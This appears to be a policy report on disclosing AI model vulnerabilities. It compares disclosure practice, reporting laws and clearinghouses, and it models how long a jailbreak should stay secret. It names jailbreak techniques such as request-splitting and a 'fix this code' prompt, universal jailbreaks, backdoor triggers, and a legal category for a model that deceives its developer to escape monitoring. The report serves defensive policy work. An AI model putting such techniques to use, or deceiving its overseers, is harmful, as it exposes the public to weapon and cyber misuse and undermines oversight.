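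The agreed period is probably the most important of these changes, because if an NDA lasted only until the vulnerability was fixed, a developer could keep a finder quiet by never finishing the fix.

In the second stage, an independent organisation would receive the reports, check the submitters' identities, and have specialists grade the results. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under one embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund supported by the developers. This would solve the problem of companies A, B and C if all three took part. But the organisation would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also don't specify how long the embargo should last or what happens when one developer is much slower than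 the others.

FLARE-AI already does part of this. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other US universities released the tool in July 2026. Its reports can go to CERT/CC, which normally publishes after 45 days. A finder who reports this way therefore has an expected publication date, which neither company's weapons bounty offers. But FLARE-AI has no power over developers, and CERT/CC turns down some valid reports. Someone who has already signed an NDA covering a jailbreak probably can't report it through FLARE-AI without permission.

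Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even if an NDA stops the finder from warning B and C, the company may still be able to warn them through the Forum. For ordinary bugs, Anthropic's policy requires finders to let it share details with third parties when a fix requires it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders can't currently tell whether they share every serious jailbreak or hardly any. Companies outside the Forum would still need another source of warnings.

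The NCSC and AISI support public reporting programmes in principle, and their advice covers both paid and unpaid ones. They recommend that developers define clearly what counts as success, look for and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique number. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also warn that a company without mature security practices may mishandle the reports it receives. The two agencies don't claim that a programme makes a model safe. Their advice would help a company run its own programme well, but it doesn't settle who should warn other developers when an attack works on several models. The agencies list such attacks as a question for further research.

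### Protection for the finder

Researchers also want a "safe harbour", a promise that a company won't take action against them for testing its products in good faith. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included one, but only 18% of the others did. They cite Longpre and colleagues, who called in 2025 for legal protection, standard report forms and a way to pass reports along the supply chain.

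Jailbreakers need a safe harbour more than most bug finders do, because asking a model for dangerous help breaks the developer's rules even when the request is a test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks when the company excludes them from its security programme. Under Anthropic's safe harbour for ordinary bugs, Anthropic alone decides whether the finder acted in good faith. It promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention suspending accounts, so a finder could still lose access to the model and be unable to check whether a fix works. The company's promise also wouldn't bind a public prosecutor.

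A safe harbour for jailbreaks could protect only people who tell the developer promptly and generate no more dangerous material than they need for proof, as Anthropic's rules already require of people who test for ordinary bugs. The developer could still ban an account that kept asking for weapon designs without filing a report.

### Degrees of publication

A finder can release some details of a vulnerability and withhold others, and each detail has different benefits and risks. Arguments about disclosure often overlook this and treat publication as a single act.

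| Detail | Who benefits | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Customers and regulators, who learn that a safeguard has failed | A reason to look for it |
| Affected models | Their users, and developers of similar models | A list of targets |
| Class of technique | Other developers and researchers who work on defences | A starting point, or nearly the whole method if it is simple |
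| Exact prompts | Researchers who want to repeat the test | A jailbreak ready to use wherever it still works |
| Harmful outputs | Specialists who judge how serious the jailbreak is | The dangerous information itself |

It is usually safe to announce early that a jailbreak exists and which models it affects. Project Zero already does much the same for software bugs. The announcement is more useful if a trusted outsider, such as AISI or CERT/CC, has confirmed the jailbreak, because otherwise customers can't tell it from a hoax. Naming a single small company's model might direct attackers to an easy target, so a finder may reasonably wait if that company has just received the report.

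The class of technique is harder to judge. A developer can learn a lot from hearing that a jailbreak splits a request into harmless-looking parts, while an attacker still has to work out how to do it. But some techniques are so simple that a description is enough to reproduce them. Any accurate description of the "fix this code" method that Amazon reported, for example, would contain most of the prompt. Before publishing a description, a finder could give it to a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt and time how long they take to reproduce the jailbreak with an AI model's help.

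Fewer people benefit from seeing the exact prompts. Other researchers need them to check the finding, but the finder can share them privately with those researchers and the affected developers. Even after one developer fixes the flaw, published prompts may help attackers find a variant or may still work on another company's model. If developer A takes 10 days to fix a jailbreak and developer C takes 40, publishing the prompts on day 10 lets anyone use them against C's model for another 30 days. The finder could instead name the flaw and the affected models on day 10 and withhold the prompts at least until C has fixed its model.

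Harmful outputs should stay private even after the model is fixed, because correct weapon instructions are just as dangerous once the prompt that produced them stops working. The developer and a specialist may need to see some of the answers to judge how serious the jailbreak is. Everyone else needs only the specialist's verdict, the number of questions the model answered, and how accurate the answers were.

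## Reporting deadlines set by law and government

A finder and a developer can usually agree on their own timetable, but some laws require developers to notify an authority within days or hours. Most of these deadlines start only when someone has exploited a flaw or suffered harm. No law in force in the EU or the United States clearly requires a developer to report a jailbreak that nobody is known to have misused. China's deadline starts when a company learns of a flaw, though the rule may not cover jailbreaks.

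### Notifying, fixing and publishing

Reporting a flaw to an authority, repairing it and telling the public are separate duties that people often confuse. A company may have to report a flaw within 24 hours, yet have no fixed date for repairing it and no duty to tell the public. Most of the rules below cover only reporting to an authority. The US government's three-day limit covers repair, and it binds the agencies that use the software, not the company that makes it. Deadlines for telling the public still come mainly from those who find the flaws, such as Project Zero.

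### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of "products with digital elements", meaning software and connected devices sold in the EU, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. Reports go through one online platform to a national computer-security team and, except in unusual cases, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

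A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, so this deadline does not limit how long the fix may take.

The law counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, according to SpringLex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. A jailbreak with no known misuse doesn't qualify. Once there is evidence, how the company learns of it doesn't matter. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, warns that a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting deadline, even for a product the company no longer supports.

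Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers an AI model depends on how the developer supplies it. An app that people install is software, and the servers it needs count as part of the product. A chatbot that people reach only through a website usually isn't covered. Model weights are harder to classify, because the law defines software as computer code and a file of learned numbers arguably isn't code. The law also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, although "stewards" of open-source projects have some reporting duties, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Serving software is the most clearly covered, and a company that sells it in the EU has to report an exploited bug in it.

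### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

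A developer's first report on a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

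The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a jailbreak that has caused no harm isn't one. Such a jailbreak is probably not a cybersecurity breach either, since the person using it gets past the model's safeguards without breaking into the developer's systems.

The AI Office might still learn of a universal jailbreak another way. Before release, signatories give the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and they must revise it if they have good reason to think their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. A jailbreak that defeats the safeguards described in the report could well give them such a reason, though the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

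### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. Two involve death or injury, either after someone steals or tampers with the weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.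 A jailbreak by itself fits none of the four, because it involves a user deceiving the model.

For hacking, the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directed a jailbroken model at every step, the developer might not have to report the attack, even if it caused enormous damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

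The version of the act that legislators passed in 2025 was broader, and covered any critical failure of a model's technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm. That could easily describe a universal jailbreak. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, brought some key definitions closer to California's. New York's much shorter deadline therefore probably applies to the same few incidents as California's.

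The California and New York laws don't lead to prompt publication, because both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Members of the public can also report incidents, but neither state's office has to review these reports.

### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products have applied since September 2021. A company that provides such a product must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report describes the affected product and versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the possible harm.

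China's rules also generally bar anyone who finds a flaw from publishing it before the provider has a fix. Finders may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the provider. If these rules apply to jailbreaks, a researcher in China who jailbroke three foreign models could warn all three developers but not AISI or CERT/CC.

It is unclear whether China's vulnerability reporting rules apply to AI models, because they were written for ordinary hardware and software. They almost certainly cover a bug in a Chinese company's serving software, but whether they cover a jailbreak depends on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, which is disputed.

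### The US clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July. It collects reports of software flaws, checks them, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches.

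Participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets no deadline for reporting a flaw to the clearinghouse, fixing it or publishing it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle reports flaws to vendors through VINCE, a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Gold Eagle supplements the existing disclosure system.

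Section 2(d) refers to "software vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention jailbreaks. The term clearly covers a bug in vLLM, but it would cover a jailbreak only under a broad reading. Officials may learn more about jailbreaks through Section 3, which calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Government testers could look for jailbreaks during that time. Section 3 also says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models, though ten days later the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline.

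### Three days to patch for federal agencies

In May 2026 CISA was considering a three-day limit for fixing exploited flaws in federal systems, down from two or three weeks, according to Information Security Buzz. On 10 June it adopted a narrower version in a binding directive, BOD 26-04. An agency has to ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
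- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the other fixed deadlines run up to 60 days, while the least urgent repairs can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines.

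CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell under the three-day deadline and that 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon finding that supports his doubt: organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list in 2025, with a median time of 43 days.

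Three days can also be too long. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Information Security Buzz that attackers exploited a flaw in the serving program LiteLLM within 36 hours of the advisory.

The directive does little about jailbreaks. CISA's list identifies flaws by CVE number, which most jailbreaks don't have. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that the three-day limit assumes a patch or other remedy already exists, and an agency that rents access to a hosted model can't make one. The agency can only stop using the model or restrict what the model is connected to.

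### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four reporting triggers do not require any harm to have occurred. The bill is therefore more likely than California's law to cover a dangerous flaw before anyone misuses it, although a jailbreak would still have to fit one of the triggers.

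The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reports that the Commerce Department would decide which models and incidents to cover, so it is unclear from the bill's text alone whether developers would have to report a jailbreak. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

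"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposed bills: a revised FRONTIER Act and the newer MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Officials with that power would probably ask developers about known jailbreaks even if no clause required a report.

### A jailbreak reported on a Monday

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak on Monday 4 January 2027, after New York's law takes effect. It works on one company's hosted model and another company's open-weight model, both large enough to be covered by the California and New York laws. Nobody is known to have misused it. The table shows which rules would apply that day and when each would require a first report or repair if it applied.

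| Rule | Does the jailbreak count on Monday? | First deadline if it did | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No, because there is no evidence of exploitation | Tuesday 5 January | National security team and ENISA |
| EU code of practice | Not as a serious incident, but the developer may have to revise its risk report | 6 to 19 January, depending on severity | AI Office |
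| California SB 53 | No | 19 January | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | Thursday 7 January | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China's vulnerability rules | Unclear, and only if a developer comes under them | Wednesday 6 January | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Gold Eagle | Voluntary, and perhaps outside its scope | None | The clearinghouse |
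| CISA's patching directive | No, unless the jailbreak has a CVE number and a remedy | Thursday 7 January, for the most urgent flaws | None, since this is a duty to repair |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Possibly | Thursday 7 January | Commerce Department |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (not law) | Depends on rules the department would write | Monday 11 January | Commerce Department |

Neither developer is clearly required to notify anyone in Europe or the United States, and none of these rules sets a deadline for fixing the model or telling the public. The researcher can still report the vulnerability through the voluntary channels or publish it.

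Now suppose that on Thursday the hosted model's developer finds from its logs that a criminal used the jailbreak to attack a power company, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries. If the disruption was serious and irreversible, the developer should notify the AI Office by Saturday. California and New York might receive no report, because the damage is below $1 billion and a person directed the attack.

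When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no logs to search. A legal reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident may therefore never start. The victim or the police are more likely to discover the misuse, and the laws that set these deadlines don't require them to tell the developer.

### Whether governments should hear early

The case for early notice is that a government can see more than any one company. Officials told The Record that Gold Eagle would keep people from duplicating work when they scan for and fix flaws. A government can also warn hospitals and power companies that a vendor doesn't know about. Panelists at a discussion described in the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) widely agreed that organisations facing dozens of new vulnerabilities a day need some institution to help them.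 Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that outside experts found the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

One objection is that attackers would want to steal a collection of unfixed flaws. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the EU's new registry an "extraordinary target". Government systems do get breached. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, describes a congressional hearing after a breach at the US Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle. Even if the breach didn't reach the clearinghouse, it could make companies more cautious about what they send there.

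The EU rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so its defenders can argue that a leak would reveal less than a leak of flaws attackers haven't found. National teams can also delay sharing a report with other countries when there are good security reasons. These limits are useful, but a flaw known to one criminal group can do far more damage if a leak reveals it to many others.

A second objection is that governments also hack, so they could exploit the flaws reported to them. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that China's system passes reported flaws to a body run by the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. This shows that the ministry had access to the flaws, but it doesn't show that the ministry used any particular one. The United States has a similar conflict of interest, since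 the NSA helps to shape Gold Eagle and also spies on foreign networks. A government could answer part of this objection by promising to pass every reported flaw to the vendor promptly and never to use it first, although outsiders would find it hard to check whether the government kept the second promise.

Companies also worry about their own legal risk. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could attract regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection against both, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A company would need to confirm that the Act is still in force before relying on it.

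The state-hacking objection is weaker for jailbreaks than for bugs in an operating system, though theft is still a serious concern. A jailbreak of a hosted model is of little use to a spy agency, because the developer can watch for it and block it, and a government may already have access to the model with fewer safeguards. For an open-weight model, an agency can remove the safeguards itself.

A finder can reduce that risk by leaving the prompts and harmful answers out of the first report to officials. A government needs to know only the kind of harm to alert companies that screen DNA orders, for instance. Officials who need to reproduce the jailbreak can ask for the prompts later, preferably through a body such as AISI that already handles such prompts.

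## Calculating how long to keep a model flaw secret

No law specifies when a finder should publish a jailbreak that nobody is known to have misused. The finder has to weigh the attacks that secrecy prevents against the delay it may cause in repairing the model and warning its users. Once a developer has fixed a hosted model, keeping the flaw secret protects almost nobody. If the flaw is in weights that people have downloaded, secrecy can keep protecting people for years, so it has no obvious end date.

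### What one more day of secrecy is worth

Suppose 100 companies run a flawed model. Each day, the person who found the flaw can either publish it, which tells every attacker, or wait another day. Waiting protects a company only if its copy still has the flaw and no attacker already knows about it. The value of the extra day is therefore the share of copies that still have the flaw, multiplied by the chance that no attacker has found it.

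In symbols, u(t) is the share of copies exposed on day t, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which hostile parties find the flaw. If that rate is constant, the chance that one of them has found it by day t is 1 − e^(−λt). One more day of secrecy at day T then saves:

e^(−λT) × u(T)

A value of 1 means that the extra day of secrecy protects every copy for that day. If nobody repairs anything, u stays at 1, and the value shrinks but never reaches zero. More secrecy always helps a little, so a deadline makes sense only if it speeds up the repair or lets users protect themselves.

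The table compares two rates of rediscovery and assumes that every copy stays exposed. The slow rate, 5.7% a year, comes from a study of flaws that a private group kept secret. The fast rate, at which hostile parties find half of all flaws within 30 days, is invented.

| | Slow: 5.7% a year | Fast: half in 30 days (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found again by day 90 | 1.4% | 87.5% |
| Value of one more day at day 90 | 0.99 | 0.125 |
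| Full days of protection from a 30-day embargo | 29.9 | 21.6 |
| Full days of protection from a 90-day embargo | 89.4 | 37.9 |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 gives up about 59 days of protection at the slow rediscovery rate, but only 16 at the fast one. If AI has made rediscovery that quick, Project Zero and Anthropic lose much less protection by moving to 30 days than they would have a few years ago. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result with a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In that model, revealing a flaw can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply.

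### Estimates of rediscovery

The slow rate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The study used data on 207 exploits from a private research group, which stood in for a government's hacking team. In the median year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. In the median 90-day period, they published 0.87%, less than the 1.4% expected at a constant rate of 5.7% a year.

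Her other results suggest a higher rate. She estimates that a quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months and that flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years would mean 13.5% became public each year, or about 3.5% in 90 days. Part of the gap may come from using medians, which hardly change when many disclosures are concentrated in a few years.

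*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often different people reported the same flaw to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android or OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of 2,679 mostly serious flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. Within three months, the share was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives a higher range, 15% to 20% a year, from the first version of *Taking Stock*. That version included some duplicates that Google's own testing system generated or that one person sent twice.

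Ablon compared a secret stock of flaws with those that later became public, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that any two parties, including the vendor's own staff, had reported to the vendor. Neither study could count criminals who found a flaw and kept quiet, but the formula requires that number.

The rediscovery rate is also unlikely to be constant. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some flaws are probably much easier to find than others, so one that nobody else has reported after a month is more likely to be hard to find. But Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only until the patch came out, because after that people have little reason to report the same flaw. This would make rediscovery seem to level off even if it continued.

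Both studies predate AI bug-finding, and nobody has published a comparable rate since. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. The models found the right flaw in six of 54 attempts. They found one FreeBSD flaw in four of nine attempts, but never found four of the others when assigned to look for them. The identifier listed for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three models, dates from May 2025, so the model tested may have been older than its label. Today's best models would probably do better. The uneven results still suggest that using a single λ for all flaws is a simplification.

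Attackers can also search more than once. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), four scans of the same code found roughly 12 to 20 more known flaws per model than one scan. Spreading the scans across different models found still more, because the models missed different flaws. This test also gave the models the vulnerable files, so searching a whole program would be harder.

More people are now searching too. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) found that CVE records credited 2.6 times as many distinct finders from January to October 2026 as a year earlier. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. These are good reasons to think rediscovery has sped up, but they don't show by how much.

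No one has measured how quickly other people independently rediscover jailbreaks. An assumption that half are rediscovered within 30 days may be too slow for a simple jailbreak like "fix this code" and too fast for one that took a specialist team months to find.

### Hosted models, downloaded weights and flaws in both

The share still exposed, u(t), depends mainly on who holds the model. For a hosted model, u(t) is easier to think of as a share of use than of copies. Suppose the developer fixes a jailbreak on day 3, leaving 1% of use exposed on older versions. That is quick but possible, since published fixes have taken between one business day and about three weeks. For downloaded weights, suppose everyone stays exposed. If a flaw affects both, with 80% of use hosted and 20% on downloaded copies, then 20.8% of use stays exposed after day 3. The inputs to these scenarios are all invented.

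The table gives the value of one more day of secrecy, as a percentage of all use protected that day.

| Flaw | Rediscovery rate | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model only | Slow | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hosted model only | Fast | 98% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Downloaded weights only | Slow | 100% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Downloaded weights only | Fast | 98% | 79% | 12.5% |
| Both | Slow | 100% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
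| Both | Fast | 98% | 16.5% | 2.6% |

For the hosted model, the fix matters far more than the rediscovery rate. Keeping the flaw secret from day 3 to day 90 would provide less total protection than keeping it secret on the first day did. The finder could therefore publish soon after a working fix.

With downloaded weights, the finder never reaches a day like that. If a 90-day embargo was worthwhile at the start, another 90 days is justified for nearly the same reason when it ends. Permanent secrecy would provide the equivalent of 17 years of full protection at the slow rate, but only about 43 days at the fast rate, most of them in the first few months. The finder could end the embargo once the remaining benefit seemed too small to matter, but would have to guess the rediscovery rate to judge when that was.

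When a flaw affects both hosted users and people who run their own copies of the model, an average across the two groups obscures their different needs. By day 10, nearly all the hosted users are safe, but the others are as exposed as they were at the start. The finder can announce that the flaw exists without waiting for the second group, but the working prompts remain dangerous to that group indefinitely.

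### Whether a deadline speeds up repair

A deadline can prevent more harm than it causes if it makes the vendor work faster. Suppose a vendor with a 90-day deadline fixes a flaw on day 80, and every copy updates at once. Under a 30-day deadline, the same vendor finishes on day 40, 10 days late. The table gives the expected number of days on which attackers know the flaw and can use it.

| Deadline and fix (invented) | Slow rediscovery | Fast rediscovery |
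|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline, fix on day 80 | 0.5 days | 43.5 days |
| 30-day deadline, fix on day 40 | 10.1 days | 18.4 days |

The shorter deadline is much better than the longer one when rediscovery is fast, but much worse when it is slow. With fast rediscovery, the vendor could miss the 30-day deadline by up to 35 days before the longer deadline became the better choice, compared with less than half a day with slow rediscovery.

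*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a public body that decides how long a software flaw stays secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. The vendor usually takes longer than would be best for society, so the public body shortens the secrecy period to get a patch sooner. This argument may be stronger for jailbreaks, because the victims are often not the developer's customers and have less influence over it.

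There is evidence that vendors respond to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. More recent data also fit the idea that vendors work to a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix flaws reported through the program was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Some of those repairs may have needed that long, but Chrome's median for outside reports in 2026 was 36 to 45 days.

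A deadline can't help much when maintainers already have more work than they can finish. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has made candidate bugs easy to find, while maintainers' time to review and release fixes remains scarce. If maintainers can fix 10 bugs a month and receive 15, at least a third of the bugs will miss a 30-day deadline, whatever order the maintainers work in. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a similar queue, in which overload also makes people worse at sorting reports.

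Some projects may already be in this position. Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026 maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 bugs that Anthropic had sent them directly. Many of the reports may have been recent, so the share will probably rise. By contrast, vendors fixed 93% of the 376 bugs that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. Project Zero sent fewer, carefully prepared reports, often to large companies, so its deadline doesn't fully explain the higher rate.

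Giving defenders a capable model before attackers can use one can also reduce exposure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that the important decision is moving from whoever finds each flaw to the AI developer, who decides how to release the model. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find and fix 271 Firefox flaws before the model's public release. Early access makes the most sense for software bugs, which defenders can repair permanently.

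### When users can protect themselves

Publication also helps people who can act without a fix. Suppose that 40% (another invented figure) of the companies running a leaky open-weight model would filter its answers or switch models as soon as they read the details. Publication would leave the other 60% exposed to every attacker. Secrecy would leave all of them exposed if a hostile party found the flaw, so it becomes the worse choice once the chance of that exceeds 60%.

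In general, the finder should publish when the chance that the flaw is still unknown to attackers falls to the share of users who would protect themselves. In this example, that happens on day 40 at the fast rate and after more than 15 years at the slow rate. If nobody can or will act, as with people who want a model without safeguards, the chance never falls that far. Arora, Telang and Xu similarly find that the embargo should be shorter when some users have a workaround.

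A finder can often do better by giving a warning without the method. If the 40% would act after learning only which model leaks and what kind of data it reveals, the finder can tell them that on day 1 and keep the prompt secret.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is that some attackers do more harm than others. It assumes that one hostile finder does as much harm as all attackers together, so secrecy is worthless once anyone hostile knows the flaw. But a spy agency might use the flaw against a few targets, while publication would give it to thousands of criminals. If the first hostile finder would cause only 10% of the harm that publication would, one more day of secrecy at day 90 provides 0.91 days of protection at the fast rediscovery rate, not 0.125. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would then lose about 56 days of protection instead of 16.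 Fast rediscovery is therefore a strong argument for a shorter embargo only if those who rediscover the flaw would use it widely or share it.

The conclusion about hosted models is weaker if the developer blocks the finder's prompt but not all of its variants. If 30% of the variants still work and rediscovery is fast, another day of secrecy on day 10 would protect 24% of use instead of 0.8%. The finder should therefore test rewritten prompts as well as the original before publishing.

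The formula also counts every exposed copy equally, although misuse of some would do far more damage than misuse of others. Multiplying the result by the expected harm per use would correct for this, but nobody has a reliable figure for rare and very serious harms. An embargo can also make a leak more likely, since each additional vendor or government office told about the flaw could leak it.

### Comparing five publication rules

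A finder can't estimate all these quantities for each flaw, so they need a simpler rule. The table applies five possible rules to four kinds of flaw. The narrow jailbreak affects one hosted model, while the universal one works on several companies' models.

| Rule | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak across vendors | Backdoor in downloaded weights | Serving-software bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
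| One fixed deadline | Works, but is often longer than necessary | Exposes the slowest vendor's users | Delays the warning for no good reason | Works if maintainers have time to make the fix |
| Deadlines by severity | Invites arguments over the score | Gives the least time to the hardest repair | Shortens the delay but doesn't remove it | Helps maintainers decide what to fix first |
| A set time after the fix | Fits well, with a final date in case no fix comes | Lets one slow vendor delay everyone | Old copies may never get the fix | Gives users time, unless attackers study the patch |
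| Staged publication | Adds little if the fix is quick | Fits best: early warning, prompts later or never | Fits best: name the file now, withhold the trigger | Lets operators restrict access before a patch exists |
| No publication | Hides the lesson from other developers | Leaves customers and unnotified vendors unaware | Protects mainly the attacker | Gives users little reason to update |

For a narrow jailbreak, the finder could publish two weeks after the fix and no later than 45 days after the report. The two weeks leave time to test variants, older versions and cloud services, and the 45-day limit applies if the developer never declares the fix complete.

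The calculation is harder for the universal jailbreak because vendors fix it at different times. Suppose three equally popular services fix it on days 5, 20 and 60. Publishing the prompts on day 30 exposes a third of users for another 30 days, which is equivalent to losing about 10 days of protection for all users at the slow rate and four at the fast one. Waiting for the last vendor avoids that loss but lets the vendor set the date. Staged publication avoids both problems by letting the finder name the affected models on day 30 while withholding the prompts.

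At least one hostile party knows about a backdoor from the start, so the formula assigns no value to secrecy. The finder can name the backdoored file immediately and withhold only the trigger.

A fixed deadline best suits bugs in serving software. Delaying disclosure further after the patch is released could still protect users from attackers who depend on published exploit code. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which half of the vulnerable machines were patched within 27 days with automatic updates and 41 days with manual ones. If updating continued at those rates, 46% of automatically updated machines and 60% of manually updated ones would still be exposed after a 30-day wait.

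Severity can help maintainers plan this work, but it is a poor guide to how long a bug will stay secret, as Silvanovich argues. Less severe bugs may even be easier to find. In figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.
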